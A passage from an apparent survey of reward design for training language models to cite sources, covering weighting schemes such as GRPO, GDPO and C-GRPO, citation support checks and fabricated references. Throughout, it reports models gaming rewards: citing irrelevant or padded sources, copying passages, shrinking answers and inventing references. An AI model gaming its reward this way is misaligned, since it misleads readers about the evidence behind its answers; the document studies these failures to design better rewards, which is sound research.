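The outcome term also includes a reward for abstaining. Standardising the terms makes their weights easier to interpret, but a high score on one term can still make up for a low score on another. Suppose half of a group's answers are right and all have average redundancy. A wrong answer one standard deviation above the mean on coverage gets −2 + 3 = 1, while a right answer one standard deviation below gets 2 − 3 = −1. The risk is smaller than this example suggests, because the judge measures coverage against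 the evidence needed for the correct answer.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) add a second step that rescales the combined advantages across the whole batch of questions. They also point out that adding the rewards before rescaling them loses information. Suppose a group has two answers, scored by two pass-or-fail rewards, and one answer fails both. GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage whether it passes one or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much for passing both as for passing one. In five training runs on using software tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO, against 30.2% with GRPO, and its formatting was correct 80.7% of the time, against 76.3%.

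Other comparisons have been less favourable. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained models with equal weights on accuracy and one other goal. For mathematics, that goal was staying within a length limit, and for tool use it was using the right format.

| Method | Maths accuracy (4B model) | Within length limit | Tool accuracy (7B model) | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 90.4 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
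| Plain weighted sum | 39.0 | 96.4 | 58.4 | 76.4 |
| Each term standardised | 38.8 | 96.2 | 44.3 | 68.0 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 97.8 | 60.1 | 68.1 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 99.9 | 63.0 | 79.2 |

GDPO left the model far less accurate at mathematics than it was before training. Standardising alone can't explain this drop, because the version without the batch step matched the plain sum. The batch step should only rescale the updates, but when many groups have no variation, it magnifies the updates from the rest. Liu and colleagues, however, found that removing this step sometimes caused training to fail. Neither experiment involved citations, so a designer has little reason to assume that either version will be stable on a new task.

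Jiang and colleagues describe their own method, DVAO, as giving more weight to terms that vary more. It multiplies each standardised term by its standard deviation, which cancels the standardising and leaves:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (sum over terms of weight × standard deviation)

The numerator is the same as for the plain sum, so the terms contribute to the update in the same proportions and only its size changes. When the terms conflict, the total reward varies little. GRPO magnifies those small differences, but DVAO does not. If the formula explains DVAO's better results, the benefit came from smaller updates on such questions, not from a new balance between the terms.

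Standardising also keeps a term at full influence after the model has mastered it, even if the remaining differences in its scores are mostly noise from the checker. In a plain sum, the term would lose influence as its scores bunched together. To reduce the influence of mastered terms, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each weight by the share of the possible reward that the model has yet to earn. If citations average 0.9 out of 1 and content averages 0.5, the factors are 0.1 and 0.5, so content counts five times as much as before relative to citations.

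This formula improved accuracy over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics, with one training run for each configuration. It assumes that a model can reach the maximum score. If a strict checker rejects a fifth of good citations, the citation term can't rise much above 0.8, but the formula still treats the gap below the maximum as room for improvement.

### When one term is easier to earn

Changing the reward weights may have little effect if the model can earn one reward much more easily than the other. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model clearly exceeded the limit more often only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

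Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, lowering the length reward's weight steadily loosened the limit, as expected. They also give a version for graded scores, which grants the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a threshold. For long answers, a designer could use it to reward citations only when the content score reaches a minimum.

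*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) found that a low weight on an extra reward could delay a collapse in the main reward but not prevent it. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with a main reward for correct answers and an extra reward for negative ones. At every weight tested, nearly all its answers ended up negative, and the main reward fell to 0.02 or 0.03. Training on correctness alone produced a main reward of 0.31, as did giving the extra reward only when the answer was correct.

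Even when the two goals are compatible, models trained with the condition solve fewer problems than models rewarded for correctness alone. When the extra reward was for brevity, the condition shortened answers by 33% on Qwen3-1.7B and 44% on the 4-billion-parameter version, but the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts fell by three to five points. Conventional ways of combining the rewards did far worse, because the models learned to just guess.

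### Citation-aware Rubric Rewards

The most complete test of this idea with citations is in *Chaining the Evidence*, published in January 2026. Its reward, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, applies to agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. Each question is a chain of clues with a short answer, and a language model breaks it into single facts before training starts. Take the question, "In which city is the tower built by the company of the engineer who designed the frame of the Statue of Liberty?" It contains three facts:

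- An engineer designed the frame of the Statue of Liberty.
- That engineer's company built a tower.
- The tower stands in a city.

The engineer, tower and city are hidden entities, which the agent has to find. A judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, names the entities in the agent's answer and checks the facts against its sources. A fact counts only if it passes three checks:

1. The final answer names every hidden entity in the fact. An agent that never mentions Gustave Eiffel gets no credit for the first two facts.
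2. The pages cited in the answer fully support the fact with those names filled in.
3. The fact connects to the final answer, either directly or through other supported facts. If the citations support the first and third facts but not the second, nothing links Eiffel to Paris, and only the third fact counts.

The rubric score is the share of facts that pass, so the agent in the last example scores 1/3. To prevent padding, the program reads at most 20 cited addresses. It pools the text from all of them, so a citation attached to the wrong sentence can still pass, as can a few irrelevant citations.

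The training method, C-GRPO, combines this score with correctness:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (rubric score / best rubric score in the group)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. Answers with format errors, and those that exceed the limits on length or searches, get 0.

| Answer | Rubric score relative to the group's best | C-GRPO | Plain sum with the same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
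| Right | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Right | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

Under C-GRPO, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. But C-GRPO divides by the group's best score, so the citation standard is relative. A right answer that establishes three facts out of ten earns the full 1.00 if no other answer in its group establishes more.

The weight of 0.3 is also nominal, because it makes a difference only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If all eight answers in a group are right, correctness doesn't vary and the citation term alone determines the advantages. For example, if half of the answers earn 1.00 and half earn 0.85, their advantages are 1 and −1, and they would be the same with a weight of 0.1.

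### Results at 4 and 30 billion parameters

*Chaining the Evidence* applied this reward to two Qwen3 models after supervised fine-tuning on 832 example searches. Reinforcement learning used 2,234 questions and allowed 64,000 tokens per search session. The table shows accuracy in percent with a limit of 128,000 tokens, except in the last column, which shows the average with the 64,000-token limit used in training. E-GRPO, a rival method, gives wrong answers partial credit for finding the right entities.

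| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA | Average | Average at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, fine-tuning only | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 | 30.3 | 22.8 |
| 4B, correctness reward only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 28.7 | 27.8 |
| 4B, E-GRPO | 14.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 30.5 | 28.5 |
| 4B, C-GRPO | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 36.6 | 32.8 |
| 30B, fine-tuning only | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
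| 30B, correctness reward only | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 | 37.0 | 35.6 |
| 30B, E-GRPO | 18.5 | 24.0 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 38.4 | 33.7 |
| 30B, C-GRPO | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 43.0 | 38.2 |

C-GRPO scored highest on every benchmark with both models. With the longer allowance, its lead over the correctness reward grew to 8.0 points for the small model and 6.0 for the large one. The paper attributes this to shortcuts taken by agents trained only on correctness, which made fewer and fewer searches and often guessed from the last few clues. These shortcuts work under a tight limit but don't make use of a longer one.

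These benchmarks measure whether the final answer is right, so they show only indirectly whether the citations improved. A smaller comparison measures citations directly, on BrowseComp questions that averaged 10.1 facts each. The fine-tuned 30B model established an average of 4.5 facts per question that passed all three checks. Training on correctness alone lowered this to 4.0, and C-GRPO raised it to 5.2. That is a modest gain on the measure the model was trained on, and about half of the facts still failed. People who reviewed a sample of 164 of the judge's decisions about facts agreed with 95.1% of them.

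The same paper also tested other weights and removed parts of the method, using the 4B model and the longer allowance.

| Citation weight and method | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correctness only) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 28.7 |
| 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 30.8 |
| 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 36.6 |
| 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 | 32.4 |
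| 0.3, names not checked | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 34.3 |
| 0.3, connections not checked | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 31.9 |
| 0.3, rubric credit for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 27.1 |

The paper suggests that a weight of 0.5 distracts the model from finding the right answer. Right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones at that weight, so the harm probably comes from penalising right answers with few citations. For example, a group might have five right answers with full rubric credit, one right answer with none, and two wrong answers. The right answer without rubric credit then has an advantage of −0.03 at a weight of 0.3 and −0.44 at 0.5.

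### Paying wrong answers for good citations

The last row of the table comes closest to testing a plain sum. When wrong answers could also earn rubric credit, the model's average fell to 27.1, below both the fine-tuned model it started from and the model trained on correctness alone.

Early in training, many groups contain no right answers and several that exceed the length limit. Suppose five of eight answers are too long and get 0, and the other three are wrong, with relative rubric scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A plain sum gives these three rewards of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, which become advantages of 2.12, 0.71 and 0.71. The best-cited wrong answer therefore gets about 80% of the 2.65 advantage that a lone right answer would get if the other seven got 0. Because rubric scores are relative, an answer with the top score may have established only two facts out of ten. C-GRPO gives all eight answers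 0, so the group provides no training signal, which is better than reinforcing wrong answers.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, found a similar problem outside citations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge that compares two answers after looking up evidence with search tools. It earned 1 point for choosing the better answer and up to 0.5 for choosing suitable tools, but the tool points counted only if its verdict was right. Without that condition, the model searched excessively in both training and testing. Without any reward for tools, it stopped searching and made worse judgements. Doubling the weight on tools while keeping the condition made no statistically significant difference.

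These results support making reward conditional on correctness wherever a program can check the answer, but they don't show that wrong answers must never receive any reward. E-GRPO rewards some wrong answers, and with the longer allowance its averages were slightly higher than those of the correctness reward for both models.

### Choosing the weights

No published set of weights is safe to copy, because its effect depends on how much each term varies for a particular model and set of questions. A designer can choose weights in six steps:

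1. Sample groups of answers from the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, and score each term separately.
2. Calculate each term's standard deviation within each group, and average it over the questions. The standard deviation across all answers is misleading, because it includes differences in difficulty between questions, which GRPO ignores.
3. Divide the influence each term should have by its standard deviation. For equal influence with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.20, the weights are in the ratio 20 to 5, or 0.8 for content and 0.2 for citations.
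4. Train with several ratios on either side of this one. Jiang and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on accuracy. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which trains a model to write reports on rare diseases, compared five sets of weights from the same fine-tuned model, with the same data and training budget, so that only the weights differed.
5. Plot content quality against citation quality for each run, using new questions and a checker that played no part in training. The total reward can't serve for this comparison, since each run defines it differently.
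6. Measure the standard deviations again during training. If one term's has shrunk, its influence has too.

The figures below are invented to show how to read the plot.

| Weight on citations | Content quality | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62 | 58 |
| 0.3 | 61 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 76 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 82 |

The run at 0.7 is worse than the run at 0.5 on both measures, so the designer can discard it. Moving from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 12 points of citation quality and loses one point of content, a trade most designers would accept. Moving from 0.3 to 0.5 gains six points of citation quality and loses four of content, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the readers need. Close results need repeat runs with different random seeds. In *MedCaseAgent*, the default weights averaged 71.7 over four measures and a set that favoured report quality and images averaged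 70.7, but one run of each isn't enough to tell whether the gap is due to chance.

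## Well-formed citations that do not support the text

Even a carefully weighted reward can omit a check of whether each citation supports the sentence it follows. Training can then produce answers that look well sourced but are not. The clearest evidence comes from *RSAT*, which trained small models to answer questions about tables, then repeated the training with one reward term removed at a time.

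### Citing the cells of a table

The model reads a table and a question, and answers in steps. Each step lists the cells it relies on by row and column, so a reader can look them up.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 example answers written by Claude Opus 4.5. A program confirmed that each answer parsed correctly, had three or four steps and cited only cells inside the table, but nothing checked whether the cited cells supported the steps. The fine-tuned models learned the properties that the program had checked. About 99% of their answers had a valid format and nearly all their citations pointed to existing cells, but their average support score was only 0.224 out of 1.

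Reinforcement learning followed, using GRPO on 500 questions with eight answers to each. The reward was:

reward = answer F1 + 0.3 × validity + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × restraint + format penalty

- Answer F1 measures how many words the final answer shares with the reference answer.
- Validity is the share of cited cells that lie inside the table.
- Support is the probability, according to a small entailment model, that the values in the cited cells establish the step. A step without citations scores 0.
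- Restraint is 1 for a step that cites up to three cells and falls evenly to 0 at eight cells.
- The format penalty is −1 if a program can't parse the output, and 0 otherwise.

Support and restraint are averages over the steps. The table shows how six models scored on 500 test questions before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Support, fine-tuning only | Support, after reinforcement learning | Answer F1, fine-tuning only | Answer F1, after reinforcement learning |
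|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.149 | 0.847 | 0.371 | 0.524 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.213 | 0.946 | 0.531 | 0.592 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.977 | 0.576 | 0.619 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.192 | 0.480 | 0.403 | 0.537 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.269 | 0.735 | 0.546 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.972 | 0.555 | 0.647 |
| Average | 0.224 | 0.826 | 0.497 | 0.585 |

Support rose for every model, and the answers improved too. The scores near 1 probably overstate how well the cells support the steps, partly because the same entailment model supplied both the reward and the test score. The checker also seems to have received the cell values without their column headings. A cell containing only "333" doesn't establish that a tower is 333 metres tall, so a strict checker should reject a step that cites only that cell. Yet in the paper's example, the trained model cites a single date cell for each step.

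The paper also reports a test of adding citations afterwards, in which the original models answered first and then matched their reasoning to cells in a second pass. Only 12.7% of these outputs had a valid format, and most of the rest were empty or in ordinary prose. This shows that small untrained models struggle with the format, but it is weak evidence on whether citations added later are less accurate.

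### Removing the support term

The team repeated the training of the two largest models without individual terms.

| Model | Version | Answer F1 | Support | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Fine-tuning only | 0.576 | 0.234 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 7B | Full reward | 0.619 | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| Qwen 7B | No support term | 0.635 | 0.117 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 7B | No restraint term | 0.612 | 0.952 | 0.604 |
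| Qwen 7B | No validity term | 0.605 | 0.934 | 0.993 |
| Llama 8B | Fine-tuning only | 0.555 | 0.288 | 0.830 |
| Llama 8B | Full reward | 0.647 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B | No support term | 0.638 | 0.031 | 0.996 |
| Llama 8B | No restraint term | 0.626 | 0.899 | 0.575 |
| Llama 8B | No validity term | 0.617 | 0.938 | 1.000 |

Without the support term, the models still gave good answers in a valid format and cited a small number of real cells, but those cells had little to do with the steps. Anyone monitoring only the remaining terms would have thought the training run was successful.

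Reinforcement learning on the other terms also pushed support well below its level after fine-tuning, from 0.234 to 0.117 for Qwen and from 0.288 to 0.031 for Llama. This drop counts against the paper's suggestion that the 22% support after fine-tuning is roughly what randomly chosen cells would achieve. The fine-tuned models had apparently learned a little about choosing cells, then lost it because the reward did not include support.

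An example shows why the reward allowed this. Suppose a table of twelve cells lists the name, city, year of completion and height of the Eiffel Tower, the Tokyo Tower and the CN Tower. The question is how much taller the Tokyo Tower is than the Eiffel Tower. Three outputs state the two heights, 330 and 333 metres, in separate steps and give the correct answer, 3 metres. They differ only in the cells they cite. Assume the checker gives each step a probability of 0.96 when the cells it cites include the right ones and 0.04 when they don't.

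| Cells cited in each step | Full reward | No support term | No restraint term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower's name and height | 1.98 | 1.50 | 1.78 |
| "Toronto" and "1976" | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| All twelve cells | 1.78 | 1.30 | 1.78 |

The full reward for the first output is 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.98. The second output earns 0.46 less, entirely because of the support term. Without that term, both outputs earn the highest reward the formula allows, and in a group containing only outputs like these, every advantage would be zero. If the output with random citations had a slightly better answer, training without the support term would favour it. With the full reward, its answer F1 would have to be 0.46 higher to make up for the citations.

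By comparison, the validity term did little, because fine-tuning had already taught the models to cite cells that exist.

Rewarding form can do harm even when the reward also measures substance. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) trained an agent to answer medical questions by searching. When the agent earned format points whether or not its answer was correct, its format score rose steadily while its correctness fluctuated without a clear trend. Giving format points only to correct answers made both scores rise. The format points were a small part of the total, but when every answer in a group is wrong, they may be the only score that varies, and their low weight then makes no difference.

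### Citing too much

Padding is as much a problem with table cells as with passages. In the last column of the tower example, citing all twelve cells earns as much as citing the right two. When *RSAT* dropped the restraint term, the models cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two. Their support scores also fell slightly, perhaps because irrelevant values caused errors in the checker.

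Over-citing can begin before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned Qwen 7B, when asked about the dates of a concert tour, cited 15 cells in one step, covering five complete rows of the table. The citation was valid, but a reader would have to search all five rows for the evidence.

The restraint term lowers a step's reward by 0.04 for each cell beyond the third, until the penalty reaches its maximum at eight cells. Since support has a weight of 0.5, one of these extra cells increases the total reward only if it raises the checker's probability by more than 0.08. But the term counts cells whether or not they are needed. A step that needs one cell can cite two irrelevant ones without penalty, while a step that adds up ten rows has to cite at least ten cells and gets no credit for restraint.

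*SelfCite* (2025) limits the length of the cited text instead. It prefers candidate citations for which deleting the cited text makes the model's own statement less likely, and keeping only the cited text leaves it likely. Both tests favour long citations, because deleting more text usually lowers the statement's likelihood further, and keeping more preserves more of what the model used. The method therefore excludes candidates longer than 384 tokens unless they consist of a single sentence. Without this limit, the average citation grew to about 122 tokens, and on the question set HotpotQA, precision fell to 79.3% and recall rose slightly to 67.9%.

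Other designs cap the number of sources. Citation-aware Rubric Rewards allows up to 20 pages, and *InternReviewer &amp; InternAdvocate* typically allows two to five references per peer review, in addition to its penalty for too many citations per source. Caps are predictable and take little compute, but they only limit the number of superfluous citations. Checking each citation separately, as Huang and colleagues did, penalises superfluous ones directly but requires many more calls to the checker.

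### Learning the reward from preferences

A designer who tries to avoid these choices by training a reward model on people's preferences between answers may end up rewarding irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared answers from two search-based models. Users tended to prefer the answer with more citations. For roughly 800 conversations, a language model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. An increase of one standard deviation in supporting citations multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.33, and the same increase in irrelevant citations multiplied them by 1.31.

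These are correlations, and other differences between the answers may explain part of them. Still, such votes would give a reward model little training signal for distinguishing citations that support a claim from those that don't.

Experts seem to react differently from users to the number of citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in source diversity raised it by 1.8 points. The method may explain part of the difference from the user votes, since this analysis held the answers' length, content and source diversity constant.

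Language models used as judges also disagree with each other. Hou and colleagues found that more citations lowered an answer's chances of being preferred by 12.8 points when the judge was Skywork-Critic-70B, which was built to act as a reward model, but made no clear difference with Gemma or Qwen. None of these judges could open the sources. A reward learned from preferences could therefore push a model to cite more or less, depending on whose preferences it learned, without checking whether the sources support the text.

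### Invented references

The systems above all cite material they were given or found. A model that answers from memory can also invent the source. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether this behaviour increases with training, and registered the hypotheses and methods before querying any model.

The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known sources, a third real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct source. Twelve openly available checkpoints answered every question without a search tool. They came from three model families of 8 to 70 billion parameters, and each family had a base model, trained only to predict text, and three versions from successive later stages of training.

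On questions about rarely cited sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final versions. The base models' rate was low because they seldom cited anything, not because they were more careful. In one model family, 5% of the base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% of the final version's.

A second experiment kept the models fixed and changed the prompt. One version contained only the question, and another added a request for at least two academic citations.

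| Models | Fabrication, question only | Fabrication, citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| After further training | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. To check whether the trained models were inventing more only because they wrote more, another prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning citations. About 45% of the trained models' answers to that prompt contained fabrications, 28 points less than when the prompt asked for citations.

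Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints. With all fifteen, the gap was 41.5 points, and the increase among trained models was almost the same as before. But one of the new models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations, so the fall among base models is not a general pattern.

Some of the increase comes from how the study counts fabrication. An answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is invented, so a model that cites more is more likely to produce one. If each citation independently had a 40% chance of being invented, 40% of answers with one citation would count as fabricated, as would 64% of answers with two. Holding the number of citations constant shrank the effect substantially in the larger set of models but did not remove it.

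The absolute rates are also uncertain. A language model with web access classified most of the doubtful citations as real or fabricated. On 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, 78% of those the model classified as fabricated were fabricated, and it identified 78% of the fabricated ones. Under the original registered procedure, which accepted more citations as real without a second check, the gap was 33.5 points instead of 47.8, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

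### A failed prediction and a simpler explanation

Naboulsi reasoned that if models had learned to fabricate because it is rewarded, training should increase fabrication most on questions about rarely cited sources, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it and so has an incentive to invent one. Instead, fabrication rose about as fast on these questions as on those about well-known sources. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so this result was weak evidence against the explanation. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly opposite to the prediction.

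The timing of the rise doesn't fit the simplest reward explanation either, because most of the increase came before the models were trained on any preference or reward. The odds of fabrication were 10 times higher than in the base models after supervised fine-tuning, and 17 times higher both after training on preferences and in the final versions. Rewards could still have contributed indirectly if the fine-tuning examples came from models that had been trained to please raters.

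Naboulsi also raises a simpler explanation. Further training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model that is asked for two citations and cannot look them up may invent them to comply. The long-answer prompt rules out length as the cause, but not compliance. Separating compliance from reward hacking would require training similar models with different rewards. Naboulsi states that the study does not prove that the reward causes fabrication.

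The study also tested whether a reward that doesn't check if sources exist could favour the models that fabricate them. A simple preference model scored answers on four surface features: the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the authors' names and the venues looked. It scored the final version's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, so nearly all of the preference came from the number of citations.

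The 86% result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the preference model seems to have learned from pairs labelled by which answer came from the more heavily trained model, not from people's ratings. If so, the result shows that the number of citations is enough to tell the two kinds of model apart. It doesn't show that the rewards used to train real models worked the same way, although the user votes in *Search Arena* make that plausible.

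### Rewarding references that exist

A direct remedy is to look up each reference and penalise the ones that don't exist. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford course project from 2026, used this approach to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer medical questions from memory. A program looked for each reference in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two indexes of scholarly work, and compared titles, authors, years and journals. The reward was:

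reward = (real references − 2 × invented references) / (all references) − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation)

An answer with no references earned −1.

Training a model with GRPO on COVID-19 questions reduced the share of references it invented from 85.5% to 76.7%, measured on four answers to each of 40 other medical questions. The number of real references rose from 168 to 287, while the model cited about as many sources per answer as before. Results were best at step 750 and then got slightly worse. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama without this training invented 68.5% of its references, so using a larger model helped more than the training did.

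The project's reward formula contains an overlooked incentive to cite nothing. If every sentence has a citation and a share v of the references is real, the reward is 3v − 2, so more than a third of the references must be real to beat the −1 for citing nothing. The average reward was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, so the model would have scored higher by leaving out references. It didn't do so, possibly because it rarely or never wrote an answer without references, and GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model generates.

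The formula also doesn't measure relevance. A model that cited one real paper after every sentence would earn the maximum of 1.0, whatever the paper was about. Goyal checked for recycled references and found no increase, but the trained model did cite famous papers more often. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study with that subject in its title, while the trained model cited better-known work on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

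*InternReviewer &amp; InternAdvocate* makes the check stricter by accepting only papers that the model's own searches returned. It subtracts one point from the whole answer if even one reference comes from outside the search results. The score for avoiding invented references rose from −0.82 for the original 30-billion-parameter model to 0.86 after training. The citation reward also checks for duplicate entries, the order of the numbers and whether the citations match the reference list, but not whether a paper supports the review's argument. The model could therefore pass these checks by searching once, retrieving a few papers on roughly the right subject, and citing any of them in the correct format.

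The table shows how the citation part of each reward would score an answer that is correctly formatted and has a citation for every sentence or step, but whose references are all irrelevant.

| Reward | All references real but irrelevant | All references invented |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal | 1.0, the maximum | −2.0 |
| *InternReviewer &amp; InternAdvocate* | No penalty | −1 |
| *RSAT* | About 0.5 of a possible 1.0 | About 0.2 |
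| Shao and colleagues | 0.4 of a possible 1.0 | 0 |
| *ATTRICITE* | 0 of a possible 1.0 | Not possible |

For RSAT, an invented reference is a citation to a cell that doesn't exist in the table. The middle column matters most once a model can search, because the model then gains little by inventing sources, and irrelevant citations become the easier way to earn points.

### Rewarding the author's own citation

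*ATTRICITE* gives no credit for citing a real but irrelevant paper. The model has five actions to find the source of a citation removed from a computer science paper. The reward is 1 if it selects the paper that the original author cited, and 0 for any other.

GRPO training on 350 passages from 2024 raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from 2025. On passages from biomedicine, a field absent from the training data, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1%. Most of the improvement on the 2025 passages came from better searching. The correct paper appeared in the search results 68.1% of the time, up from 58.6%, and when it appeared, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%.

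The strict reward can teach a model distinctions that a check for existence would miss. One passage cited AdaFuse, a method that combines several camera views to locate people's joints. Both the original and the trained model found the right paper, but only the trained model selected it. The original model selected a different paper with the same short name, about recognising actions in video. Both papers exist, so a reward for existence would have scored the two choices the same.

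Adding a small reward for an easier step did not help. In one variant, the model earned an extra 0.1 whenever the correct paper appeared in its search results, even if it then selected another. With 350 training passages, this version reached 52.0%, almost eight points below the original reward. With 1,000 passages, the two were about equal. GRPO's rescaling could explain the early harm. When all eight attempts select the wrong paper but one has the right paper in its search results, that attempt gets as large an advantage as it would for being the only one to select correctly.

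Even a perfect score would not mean the cited papers support the text. When reviewers examined 100 of the authors' original citations, 68 directly supported the passage and five partly supported it. Another 20 gave background, six were merely related and one was unclear. For 15 passages, the reviewers also thought the authors could plausibly have cited another paper. The reward would score that paper 0 even if it supported the passage better, and would give a full score to an original citation that was only loosely related.

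## Copying, shortening and saying nothing

A reward that checks whether the sources support each sentence prevents the failures in the previous section, but a model can pass this check and still write worse answers. Suppose a user asks when builders completed the Eiffel Tower and how long the work took. Passage A supports every one of these answers:

- "Construction of the Eiffel Tower began in January 1887 and ended in March 1889."
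- "The work ended in 1889."
- "The Eiffel Tower was completed."

The copied answer leaves the reader to work out how long construction took, the short one ignores half of the question, and the last adds no information to the question. A reward equal to the share of supported sentences gives all three the maximum. Pham and colleagues measured how strongly such a reward favours answers like these and designed an alternative.

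### Why rewarding support encourages copying

An answer's copy share is the fraction of its words in runs of five or more consecutive words that also appear in the passages. A sentence is copied if at least half of its words are in such runs, and authored otherwise. A sentence is vacuous if a checker accepts it when given only the question, as it would accept "The Eiffel Tower was completed." A grounded sentence is authored, not vacuous, and supported by the passages.

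Copied sentences rarely fail a support check. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions, and the checker rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones. Entailment models tend to accept sentences that share many words with the source, so checker errors could explain part of this gap. But people who labelled 131,087 sentences from other models' answers also found a large gap, with errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones.

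The gap translates directly into reward. The reward is the average support rate of the two kinds of sentence, weighted by how common each kind is:

reward = copied share × copied support + (1 − copied share) × authored support

Here the copied share is the fraction of sentences that are copied. Rearranging gives:

reward = authored support + copied share × (copied support − authored support)

About 85% of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B writes itself are supported, compared with about 96% of those it copies. If the model copies 40% of its sentences, the reward is 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.894. If it copies 70%, the reward rises to 0.927, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable. To reach 0.927 while still copying 40%, the model would have to cut the unsupported share of its own sentences from 15% to 9.5%.

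Using the reward only to select answers also increases copying. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-reward answer out of eight, the copy share rose for every model and set of questions. The preference also extends to sentences that aren't copied verbatim. Among authored sentences that were either grounded or unsupported, the checker accepted 91.4% of the third with wording closest to the passages, but 74.8% of the third with wording furthest from them.

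### What the model learned, and three defences

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward for the share of supported sentences and no term for content. In the table, exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text, and the vacuous column gives the share of supported authored sentences that are vacuous. All figures except word counts are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words | Copy share | Refusals | Vacuous |
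|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 74 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 14 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 37 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 56 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
| DPO, equal copying in each pair | 90.4 | 43.8 | 60 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

Under plain GRPO, the reward nearly reached its maximum while answers shrank from 74 words to 14. In the end, 81% of them contained no authored sentence.

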